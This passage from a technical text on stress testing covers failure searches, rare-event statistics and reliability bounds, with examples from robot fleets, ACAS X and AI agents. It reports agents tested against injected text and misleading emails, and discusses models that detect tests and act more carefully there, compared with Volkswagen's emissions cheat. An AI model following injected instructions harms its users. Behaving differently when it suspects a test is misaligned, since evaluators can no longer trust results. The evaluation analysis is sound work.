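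|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Authority only | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| Injection only | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| Boundary only | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| Fault only | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All four | 31.3% | 38.2 |

Together, the four hazards lowered the pass rate by 38.2 points on average, more than any single hazard did but much less than the 67.3 points that the separate drops add up to. Adding the drops overstates the expected damage, because a task that one hazard has already spoiled can't fail again. A fairer comparison assumes that the hazards act independently. Authority alone left 54 per cent of the original passes, injection 90, boundary 77 and fault 81. Multiplying these leaves 31 per cent of the original passes, or a pass rate of about 21 per cent. The actual pass rate was 31.3 per cent, and all 16 models did better than independence would predict.

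Lia and Dipta infer that the hazards often cause the same tasks to fail. In some runs, one hazard may also have prevented another from taking effect. For example, an agent that followed the friend's email might never have sent the command that would have returned an error.

Four models passed more often with all four hazards than with authority alone. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 45.6 to 56.0 per cent and Claude Opus 5 from 35.4 to 45.8. The versions differ slightly in their number of tasks, but too little to explain a ten-point gap. Perhaps an obviously suspicious message made these models more careful about the friendly one. A developer who ran only the combined test would have thought them safer from a misleading email than they were.

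Harm followed a similar pattern. The agents caused irreversible effects outside the task in 25.2 per cent of runs with only the boundary hazard and in 20.0 per cent of runs with all four hazards.

Some evidence points in the other direction. The grading software flagged failures in the combined runs, and 18.9 per cent of them appeared in none of the matching single-hazard runs. These could be true interactions, but Lia and Dipta call the figure an upper bound. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so a failure that happens half the time will often be missing from the matching run by chance. One way to estimate the effect of chance would be to compare repeated runs of the same version and count the failures that appear in only one.

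The study also shows that adding a stress to a test doesn't guarantee that the system meets it. In the combined version, the message from the other person reached the agent in 77 per cent of runs on average, but in only 50 per cent for one of the weaker models. A model that never opens the email will look resistant to it. Placement also mattered, as injected text reduced the number of passes by 3.6 per cent when it was in an email and by 24.3 per cent when it was in a text message. The agents also had instructions never to ask anyone for confirmation, which ruled out the most sensible response to a doubtful request. Agents that are free to ask might do much better.

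### When to stop

To protect people and equipment, testers mainly need a rule for when to end a single run, such as the knock-it-off criteria in flight testing. They also need a rule for how long to stay at one level. The engineers testing the robots fixed 200 shifts per fleet size in advance. If they had let themselves stop whenever the results looked good, they could have moved on after 30 clean shifts with twelve robots, which would happen about 40 per cent of the time.

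The test programme should continue beyond the conditions of intended use, because use tends to grow (the hospital may buy four more robots) and because severe tests make rare failures common enough to see. Ten shifts with sixteen robots have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one blocked exit, while ten shifts with twelve robots would produce none about three times in four. A sensible plan would be to test sixteen robots, fix what fails, and then repeat the tests at all four fleet sizes, because the fix may cause failures at a fleet size that previously had none.

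A failure under stress far beyond normal use is weak evidence about a product's reliability. The National Academies note that HALT aims to induce failures that are unlikely under normal conditions, and that its results are not meant for assessing reliability. Surviving extreme stress is also weak evidence. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, examines claims that a product is reliable because a few units survived one very high stress. Such claims depend on knowing how the stress relates to the probability of failure, and that relationship is often uncertain.

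GlobalSpec's *The 10 key elements of successful highly accelerated life testing* suggests that before dismissing a failure beyond the specification as the test's fault, engineers should ask whether anyone understands it well enough to say if it could also occur at lower stress. The blocked exits at sixteen robots could, because three robots are enough to block an exit. If the engineers simulated sixty robots and found that they filled the corridor from end to end, they could set that result aside, because twelve robots are too few to fill it.

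One disputed case is the module-level battery test, in which testers heat one cell and may heat several at once if the runaway doesn't spread. IEEE Electrification (2021) reports an objection that this is unrealistic, because the most likely cause of a real fire is a short circuit inside a single cell, and simultaneous short circuits in neighbouring cells are extremely improbable. The reply is that an electric arc could heat several cells together. The objection assumes that the cells fail independently, but an arc is a shared cause, like the power supply that made two pumps fail together in the fault tree. Before testers call a condition unrealistic because it needs several unlikely events, they should look for one event that could cause them all.

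## Algorithms that search for severe cases

A simulator can run thousands of tests overnight, far more than a team could plan by raising severity one step at a time. The simplest method is to draw the conditions of each run at random, in the proportions expected in real use, and count the failures. This works badly for rare failures. Suppose the hospital's robots block an exit for more than ten minutes in one shift out of a million. A batch of 10,000 random shifts then has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and nearly all the computing time goes into simulating shifts without trouble.

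Search algorithms use the results of earlier runs to choose the conditions of later ones. Engineers use them to find a failure so that someone can fix it, or to estimate how often it will happen. An algorithm that does one well may be useless for the other. If it picks conditions in which the simulated robots are more likely to fail, and they block an exit in 18 of 100 runs, that doesn't mean the robots will block an exit in 18 per cent of the hospital's shifts.

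### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* is a method for finding the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the three things it needs, which are a simulator, a set of disturbances and a reward. The simulator contains the system and its surroundings and advances them one time step at a time. The disturbances are random events in those surroundings, such as the wind or the movements of other drivers, and each has an estimated probability. The reward is a score that the algorithm tries to raise by choosing disturbances.

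If x is the disturbance at each step and s is the state of the simulation, the algorithm looks for the run with the highest value of

p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among the runs that end in a failure. The reward has three terms:

- At each step, the algorithm receives log p(x | s), which is a small penalty for a likely disturbance and a large one for an unlikely disturbance.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
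- If the run ends without one, it receives a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how far the run was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total is higher for more likely runs. For example, suppose two simulated runs both end with a jam at the fire door. In one, three nurses step into a corridor at the wrong moment, each with a probability of 1 in 10, so the run has a probability of 1 in 1,000. In the other, a lift breaks down (1 in 1,000) and a radio message arrives late (1 in 100), so the run has a probability of 1 in 100,000. In base-10 logarithms, the runs score −3 and −5 before the bonus, so the algorithm returns the run with the nurses.

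Without this term, the search would often return useless results. Lee and colleagues point out that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, so a search for any collision will find one that no automated car could have avoided.

Most early runs don't fail, so the algorithm uses the miss distance to rank them. For the fire door, the miss distance could be the number of seconds between the arrival of the first robot and the third. A run with a gap of eight seconds is then a better starting point than one with a gap of two minutes.

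### Near-collisions with ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically.

The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers could not see or set their internal state. Instead, they let the algorithm choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which are numbers that fix the "random" draws that follow. Replaying the same seeds repeats a run exactly, and changing only the later seeds repeats the run up to that point and then changes what follows. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) adds that using seeds is also practical, because a simulator with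 models of sensors, aircraft and pilots is too complicated to control piece by piece.

The algorithm builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. In each run it follows branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has rarely visited, and picks seeds at random once it leaves the tree. It made 2,000 runs for each encounter between two aircraft and 1,000 for each encounter between three.

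The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, whose starting positions were drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. It also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, which started with all the aircraft flying towards a common point. Given the same computing time as the search, random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none at any of the time limits the researchers tried. The search may have missed possible near-collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters.

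Most of the near-collisions had several causes. In one, a simulated pilot took five seconds to react to an instruction to climb, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. When the pilot obeyed, the pilot's aircraft was already below the other one and climbed towards it.

One of the three-aircraft cases is an emergent failure very similar to the jam at the fire door. Pairs of aircraft with these systems exchange messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. When three aircraft meet, one may receive contradictory messages from the other two, and normally it stays level while the others fly around it. In the cases the search found, all three received contradictory messages and the same instruction, so they closed in on one another without gaining any vertical separation.

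The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem and were working on it. The result is therefore good evidence that a search can find a real interaction failure without knowledge of the system's internals, but it does not show that a search can find failures the developers have missed.

Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and its predecessor, TCAS, does not. They ran a simulator of each system side by side on the same seeds and rewarded near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near-collision with ACAS X. When they swapped the two systems, 39 runs contained a near-collision with TCAS.

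Some of these cases result from a deliberate design choice. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later than TCAS, which avoids many needless alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Designers can use such examples to judge the trade-off. The counts are not accident rates, but they agree with random simulations. In sets of up to 75 million simulated encounters, near-collisions were 17 to 54 per cent less likely with ACAS X than with TCAS.

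### Simulated people in robot workcells

*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024), a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, takes a similar approach to factory robots that share a workspace with people. An algorithm controls a simulated worker and looks for behaviour that the robot responds to unsafely.

Huck explains the idea with a worker on a grid, three squares from a running robot. A sensor stops the robot when the worker enters a monitored area around it, but the worker can take two steps in the time the robot takes to stop. If the worker walks straight ahead, the robot stops in time. If the worker goes two squares left, three forward and two right, only one step crosses the monitored area, and the worker reaches the robot while it is still moving. The sensor and the brakes both work, and the hazard comes from the combination of the stopping time,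 the shape of the monitored area and the worker's route.

This is easy to spot on a small grid. But four possible directions give 4⁷ = 16,384 sequences of seven steps, and a real worker can also lean over the sensor's field or turn back for a dropped part. As with the Petri nets for the robot fleet, adding detail soon creates too many possibilities to try them all. Huck calls this a fundamental trade-off.

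*Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) divides the work between two models to avoid this problem. Its example is a workstation where a worker places a part in front of a robot and starts the robot from a control panel. A laser scanner stops the robot if the worker comes close, but the worker can override the scanner to inspect the job.

The simpler model contains only events, such as "press start" or "enter the robot's area", with no durations. A computer can explore the whole model, and doing so produced 22 sequences of up to ten events in which the worker's actions could lead to a collision. In one, the worker starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part from the table and puts it down in front of the running robot.

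Because the simple model has no durations, it also includes sequences that could not happen with real timing. The researchers therefore replay the worker's actions in a detailed simulation, let the simulated robot react, and score the danger:

- The score is 0 if the robot is moving more slowly than 250 millimetres per second.
- If the robot is faster but does not touch the worker, the score rises towards 1 as the gap closes.
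- If the faster robot hits the worker, the score is 1 plus the force of the collision divided by the permitted force, so anything above 2 is over the limit.

Huck and colleagues report that combining a simple model with simulation revealed significantly more hazards than simulation alone. This makes sense because the simple model guides the search. In the thesis, Huck also reports cases where simulation alone had advantages, and presents both methods as additions to existing hazard analysis rather than replacements.

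The thesis experiments used robot cells with design flaws that Huck had built in deliberately. Because the flaws were known, it was easy to check whether a search found them. But a person had already thought of these flaws, so a search could do well on them and still miss the ones that engineers introduce by accident.

Engineers can also search for conditions that break the assumptions behind a hazard analysis. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) starts from an STPA of a car whose doors lock while it is moving and unlock when it stops. The controller detects movement from the wheels, so the analysis includes the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the car moves. The researchers propose searching a driving simulator for conditions that break such assumptions. For example, if the car slid on ice with its wheels locked, its doors would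 unlock during the slide. The work is only a proof of concept, but it gives the search a clear target and lets analysts check assumptions they might never have questioned.

### Subset simulation

Unlike these searches, *subset simulation* estimates the probability of a failure. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed it for structures such as tall buildings and bridges in earthquakes. It breaks a small probability into a product of larger ones. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains this with coins. A long run of heads is rare, but the chance of heads on the next flip is still a half, even if every flip so far has been heads.

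For the robots, let the severity measure y be the longest time for which any exit stays blocked during a shift. A failure is a shift with y above 600 seconds. Now choose six rising thresholds, the last of which is 600 seconds, and write F₁ for the event that y exceeds the first threshold, F₂ for the event that it exceeds the second, and so on. A shift that exceeds one threshold has also exceeded all the lower ones, so

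P(F₆) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F₄ | F₃) × P(F₅ | F₄) × P(F₆ | F₅)

Here P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of exceeding the second threshold given that the shift has exceeded the first. If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million. Simulation can estimate a probability of 0.1 quite easily.

The engineers don't need to know good thresholds in advance, because the runs supply them:

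1. Simulate 1,000 random shifts and rank them by y. Place the first threshold between the 100th and 101st worst, perhaps at 20 seconds. The first factor is then 0.1 by construction.
2. Take the 100 worst shifts as starting points. From each, generate a chain of nine more by making small random changes to conditions such as arrival times, while keeping each condition as common or rare as it is in real use. If a changed shift falls below the threshold, discard it and count the previous one again.
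3. This gives 1,000 shifts above the first threshold, including the 100 starting points. Place the second threshold so that the worst 100 exceed it, and repeat.
4. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 shifts at a level exceed 600 seconds.

The first level costs 1,000 runs and each of the five later ones costs 900, so the total is 5,500.

The relative error of a failure probability p estimated by random simulation (the estimate's standard deviation divided by p) is about 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs. An error of 10 per cent requires Np = 100, or enough runs to produce about a hundred failures. If p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

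Comparing 5,500 with 100 million exaggerates the saving, because the cheaper estimate is less accurate. Zuev, Beck and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*, give an approximate formula for its error:

(relative error)² ≈ m × (1 − p₀) × (1 + γ) / (n × p₀)

Here m is the number of factors, p₀ is the value of each factor, n is the number of samples per level, and γ measures how strongly the samples at a level resemble one another. With six factors of 0.1, 1,000 samples and γ = 0, the error is √0.054, or about 23 per cent.

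In practice γ is above 0, because the algorithm makes each new shift by altering the one before. Very small changes produce near copies, while large ones put most new shifts below the threshold, so the chain consists mostly of exact repeats. In both cases the samples hold less information than independent ones would. With γ = 2, a thousand samples are equivalent to only about 333 independent ones, and the error rises to about 40 per cent. Zuev and colleagues recommend adjusting the size of the changes until the algorithm accepts 30 to 50 per cent of the new shifts.

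The formula gives these comparisons for a failure probability of one in a million:

| Method | Runs | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 100 million | 10% |
| Random simulation | 18.5 million | 23% |
| Subset simulation, independent samples | 5,500 | 23% |
| Subset simulation, γ = 2 | 5,500 | 40% |
| Subset simulation, γ = 2, 16,200 samples per level | 89,100 | 10% |

Even with correlated samples, subset simulation needs about a thousand times fewer runs for the same accuracy. However, the true error may be larger than the formula gives, because the formula assumes that chains from different starting points are unrelated. Zuev and colleagues warn that this assumption may not always hold.

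In Zuev's demonstration, the true probability of failure was one in ten billion. With 9,100 runs, the method gave an estimate of 1.58 in ten billion, which is 58 per cent too high but of the right order of magnitude. Random simulation with the same number of runs would almost certainly have found no failures.

The method still needs a fairly fast simulator. If each run takes an hour, 5,500 runs take about 229 days on one computer. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes the standard algorithm as inapplicable when runs take a lot of computing time. It also traces the algorithm's basic idea to importance splitting, a much older technique.

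### Importance sampling and learned traffic

Engineers who know which conditions matter can use *importance sampling*. They simulate those conditions more often than they occur in reality, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose a lift is out of service in 1 shift in 1,000. The robots block an exit for ten minutes in 1 in 1,000 of those shifts, and never when the lift is working. The engineers simulate 10,000 shifts and put the lift out of service in half of them. They can expect about five blocked exits among the 5,000 affected shifts. Since they made the fault 500 times as common as it is in reality, each blocked exit counts as 1/500. The estimated probability of a blocked exit per shift is 5 × (1/500) / 10,000, or one in a million.

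In traffic, the dangerous conditions are harder to choose by hand because they depend on what several drivers do over several seconds. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a way to learn them. The simulated cars around the automated car behave normally most of the time but learn when to make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Almost all ordinary driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then weighted the crashes, as in importance sampling, to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic.

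They tested a real automated car on test tracks, with simulated traffic around it, and claimed the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. That speedup is plausible, since the table above shows similar savings for a rare failure. But the weights come from a model of how people normally drive. If the model makes sudden braking half as common as it really is, each crash caused by sudden braking will get half the weight it should.

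When a system can fail in several unrelated ways, a search may concentrate on one and miss the others. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling for such systems.

### Searches on language-model agents

Researchers already generate tests for AI agents automatically. In *ASEval*, for example, Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) produced 2,254 multi-turn test cases and ran them on agents built on 11 models. But their pipeline writes the cases before it runs them, whereas adaptive stress testing uses the result of each run to choose the next. The attacker in VERA comes closer to this because it changes its approach after a refusal.

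A full version would need a miss distance, which measures how close an agent came to failure, and a probability for each disturbance, such as an ambiguous email or a slow reply from a payment service. Both are easy to define for aircraft but hard to define for agents. For example, an agent that opens the wrong folder and then closes it may have been one step from deleting the files, or it may have been checking carefully. A company could estimate the probabilities from its own records. Without them, a search would tend to return strange conversations that users are unlikely to have.

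### How a search can mislead

An algorithm that looks for failures will also find faults in the simulator. For example, if simulated robots can get stuck in a wall when they turn at one unusual angle, random runs will rarely include that angle, but a search rewarded for finding stationary robots may return to it repeatedly. In the ACAS X study, some near-collisions began when a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the early traffic alerts that would have made the pilot aware of the other aircraft, and Lee and colleagues conclude that these cases are even rarer than their model predicts. Engineers can guard against such errors by replaying each failure on a more detailed simulator or, if it is safe, on the real system.

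Errors in an estimated probability are harder to notice because there is no single run to inspect. The 10 per cent error in the table includes only random sampling error. If real nurses take twice as long to leave a doorway as the simulated ones, 100 million runs will give a precise estimate that does not apply to the real hospital.

A poorly chosen severity measure can also make the search miss the most common cause of a failure. Suppose exits become blocked in two ways. Busy mealtimes cause it once in a million shifts, and the blocked time rises gradually with the traffic. A software update that stops every robot causes it once in 100,000 shifts, without warning. The true probability is then 11 in a million. Subset simulation keeps the shifts with the longest blocked times, which are busy mealtimes, and generates further runs from them. If each of its 5,500 runs has a 1 in 100,000 chance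 of including the update, it will miss the update about 95 per cent of the time and report roughly one in a million. Engineers who repeat the calculation as a check will probably get the same wrong answer.

A small error in the measure can reverse a search. One formula in Huck's thesis has an inequality the wrong way round, so it counts a collision as safe when the force exceeds the limit. The accompanying text states the rule correctly, so this is surely a misprint, but an algorithm that used the printed formula would report gentle contacts as hazards and miss violent ones.

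Searches also tend to return many versions of one failure, because a small change to a run that failed usually produces another failure. The 28 near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found with ACAS X came from only 10 of the 2,700 starting encounters. As with anomalies from ordinary tests, the team has to group the runs by cause before it counts hazards. It can then fix the most common cause and search again, or lower the reward for runs that resemble earlier failures.

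No search can find an interaction that the simulator doesn't include. In the ACAS X simulator, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed instructions after a fixed delay, so the search could not find a near-collision that began with a faulty altitude reading or with a pilot following a controller's order instead of the system's. If another company's cleaning robots use the hospital's fire door at night, a simulator that contains only the delivery robots will never show the two fleets blocking each other. The engineers would have to add the cleaning robots to the simulator or watch both fleets in the real corridor.

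## What test results show about hazards not yet seen

Suppose the engineers do watch both fleets in the real corridor for 200 night shifts, and no exit is blocked. This result sets an upper limit on how often the robots can be failing, provided that future nights resemble those 200.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a shift produces a blocked exit. If shifts are independent, the chance of n clean shifts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of p at which such a record would be a 1-in-20 event:

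(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With any higher p, a clean record would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, a shortcut known as the *rule of three*. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. After 200 clean nights, the 95 per cent bound is 1.5 per cent, or about one night in 67. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 200 nights cannot show that.

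The same rule applies to hours or miles. To show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a target often set for systems that lives depend on, engineers need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of running one copy of the system.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to automated cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

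Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To estimate it to within 20 per cent, the developers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an email discussion among safety engineers, asked why anyone would assume only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles takes 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already released them, so this method measures safety only after the decision to release.

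### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

More computers or a cleverer analysis might seem to shorten the wait. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA, argue that neither does. Their argument has five steps:

1. Software that controls an aircraft or a reactor needs a failure probability of about one in ten million to one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours.
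2. Software doesn't wear out, so a program is either right or wrong for a given input. But the inputs arrive unpredictably, so engineers can treat each one as having a small, constant chance of causing a failure.
3. To measure a failure rate, testers have to wait for at least one failure. At one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, the average wait is 1.14 million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.
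4. Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed doesn't help enough. As programmers removed bugs from one experimental program, the share of inputs on which it failed fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.
5. Separately written versions that vote on each output don't help either, because nobody can show that they fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. That is hundreds of times more often than independence predicts, yet testers could run the versions for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure.

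Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or give up on proving the failure rate by experiment. Direct evidence supports the fifth step. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. The second step's assumption of a constant chance of failure is open to doubt, but a chance that changes during a mission would take even more testing to measure.

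Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. A user wants to know how likely the system is to survive some future period. If an assessor begins by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after t clean hours the chance of t₀ more is

t / (t + t₀)

The formula is a special case of one derived by Littlewood and Wright (1997) in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. To expect a billion clean hours, the assessor needs either a test about that long or a strong belief in the system before testing. That belief could come from the design method, similar products or mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini's last premise is that none of these has a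 track record that would justify a figure like one in a billion.

Neither argument shows that the software is unreliable, because testers could not prove a program perfect by running it, even if it were.

### Prior evidence, faster tests and smaller claims

One response to testers' need for prior belief is to use as little of it as possible. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, an assessor states one limited belief, such as the chance that a program has no faults, and assumes the worst about everything else. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) cites work that combines test results with evidence that a program is free of faults to get predictions that are more practical but still conservative.

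Suppose an assessor has studied the software that grants robots permission to enter a fire doorway, and is 90 per cent sure that it contains no fault. The software then handles n requests correctly. Let y be the chance that a faulty program would also have handled them all. The chance of a failure in the next n requests is

0.1 × y × (1 − y) / (0.9 + 0.1 × y)

The assessor doesn't know y and so assumes the worst value, which is about 0.49. If y were much lower, a faulty program would probably have failed already, and if it were much higher, the program would probably survive the next n requests too. The chance of failure in the next n requests is then at most 2.6 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for an assessor with no prior belief. For the next 10n requests, the limit is 7.3 per cent.

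This is a large gain from a modest belief, but the test can't confirm the 90 per cent. The limit also rises towards 10 per cent over a long enough future, so an assessor who wants a limit of one in a billion over the system's life must start with a correspondingly extreme belief that it has no faults. Few people would claim to be 90 per cent sure of that for a language model.

Accelerated testing replaces waiting with computing. Butler and Finelli calculated the average wait for a failure when each test takes a tenth of a second and the target is one in a billion for ten hours:

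| How often the real system receives an input | Average wait for a failure |
|---|---|
| 10 times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

The method therefore suits systems that act rarely. A flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second. Systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, so the estimates in the lower rows are optimistic.

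Computers have become much cheaper since then. With 10,000 simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, 3 billion simulated hours would take 300 hours. But the simulator would have to be accurate to the same standard, even for radio faults that happen once in a million hours.

The most practical reply is to claim less. Littlewood and Wright describe a nuclear reactor whose software had to shut it down safely when sensors detected trouble. The owner aimed to show less than one failure per 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 demands without a failure at 99 per cent confidence. This modest target was enough because the plant had other defences, including a simple backup system without software. Similarly, human drivers in the RAND figures have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so automated cars would need to drive only about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show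 that they do no worse. That would take the hundred cars about 65 days.

A low failure rate can still mean a lot of harm if a system is used heavily. A company could show with 30,000 failure-free test runs that its AI agent mishandles fewer than one task in 10,000. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, it could still mishandle up to 100 of them.

### When a clean record stops applying

Each of these calculations assumes that the future will be like the test. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, consider this assumption unwarranted for most software. In one of their examples, a program can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a fault, then fail on 29 February 2020. In another, a counter overflows after 65,535 correct runs. They also object to adding up hours across copies, since running a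 million copies for an hour each reveals nothing about what happens in the second hour.

Ladkin and Littlewood defend the statistics but attach very strict conditions. Future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the test inputs, and the testers must detect every failure. Under these conditions, the leap-year record never supported a claim about 29 February, because the test period did not include that date. Both pairs would reject the claim, and they disagree mainly about whether anyone can meet the conditions in practice.

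Even a careful engineer can overlook a difference between the test and later use. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals and had been built to avoid them. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. Testing with a good GPS signal would not have revealed this dependence, however many hours the software ran without failure.

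The rule of three assumes that testing detects every failure. If a test oracle catches only half the failures, n clean runs count as n/2, and the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Stress tests and the operational profile

Stress tests deliberately use conditions that differ from real use. In the simulations with sixteen robots, an exit was blocked in 29 per cent of shifts, but that is not the failure rate for a hospital with twelve robots. To estimate a real failure rate from stress tests, engineers need the *operational profile*, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. They multiply the failure rate in each situation by its share of real use, then add the results.

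Suppose the engineers simulate 200 shifts in each of three situations.

| Situation | Share of real shifts | Shifts with a blocked exit | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0 of 200 | 0% |
| Very busy | 4.9% | 4 of 200 | 0.10% |
| Lift out of service | 0.1% | 60 of 200 | 0.03% |

The weighted estimate is 0.13 per cent of shifts. Simply counting failures in all 600 shifts would give almost 11 per cent, because the engineers simulated the broken lift far more often than it occurs.

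The row with no failures could change the estimate most. By the rule of three, 200 ordinary shifts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent. Because ordinary shifts make up 95 per cent of use, they could add 1.4 percentage points to the overall rate, ten times the whole estimate. A team that wants to estimate the failure rate should spend much of its time on ordinary shifts, while a team that only wants to find hazards would learn more from shifts with a broken lift.

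DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* illustrates the same trade-off with one car following another. Importance sampling and subset simulation avoid it by keeping track of the probabilities. Without those probabilities, a stress test shows only that a failure is possible. For example, the attacks in VERA succeeded 93.9 per cent of the time, but nobody knows how often real users or tool results behave like those attacks, so this rate can't be read as the share of users' sessions that end in harm.

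### AI models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, which can make the test unrepresentative. In a sandbox, these signs may include an email account with only four messages or a company with an implausible name. Language models' written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects such signs, it will perform better in the sandbox than in real use.

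A model can behave more cautiously in tests without any intention to deceive. It may have learned during training that tasks of a certain style call for caution, much as people drive more carefully during a driving test. The result can still resemble deliberate cheating, such as Volkswagen's use of software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only then. The cars appeared clean in the laboratory, and researchers found the excess pollution only when they measured the exhaust on the road.

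This raises the rule-of-three bound, just as an oracle that misses failures does. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test runs without harm, which suggests an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on its failure rate. If it recognised 90 per cent of the runs as tests and was always careful in those, only the other 1,000 show how it behaves when it doesn't notice a test, and the bound rises tenfold to 0.3 per cent. If it recognised every run, the tests would set no upper bound on its failure rate in real use.

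Testers rarely know that percentage. They can count the runs in which the model mentions a test, but a sign of testing may change the model's behavior without being mentioned. Tests can also overstate the danger, because an agent may delete a file system it has judged to be fake when it would leave a real one alone.

Testers can partly check whether tests are representative by comparing an agent's ordinary behaviour in tests and in real use. If the agent asks for confirmation before 40 per cent of payments in the sandbox but only 15 per cent of similar payments in real use, the tests aren't representative, whatever the reason. Testers can also build cases from real tasks, with the private details replaced, so that the agent sees fewer signs that it is being tested. Both methods need records of real use, so they work best for a new version of an agent that people already use. Monitoring in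 service has to provide the rest of the evidence.

### Testing again after a fix

When a test fails, the team fixes the fault and then has to decide how much of the earlier failure-free testing still counts. Littlewood and Wright show that starting again from zero and requiring the same test as before can be too lenient, even though it gives no credit for the earlier successes.

In the nuclear example, the first test requires 4,602 demands without a failure by the Bayesian calculation, or 4,603 by the classical one. If the system fails on the first demand, restarting the count from zero ignores evidence that the software is poor. A team allowed unlimited attempts will also pass eventually, even if nobody fixes anything, because a system with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 demands has a 1 per cent chance of passing on each attempt.

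Littlewood and Wright keep the failure in the calculation. They compare two versions of the target, one requiring 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 demands and the other a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Both initially require 4,602 demands without a failure.

| Demand on which the first test failed | Further clean demands for the first target | Further clean demands for the second target |
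|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

A late failure makes the next test shorter under the first target, but every failure makes it longer under the second. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second because a system that has just failed should have to pass a harder test. The second target also addresses whether the system will work during a period of use, which is what a user cares about.

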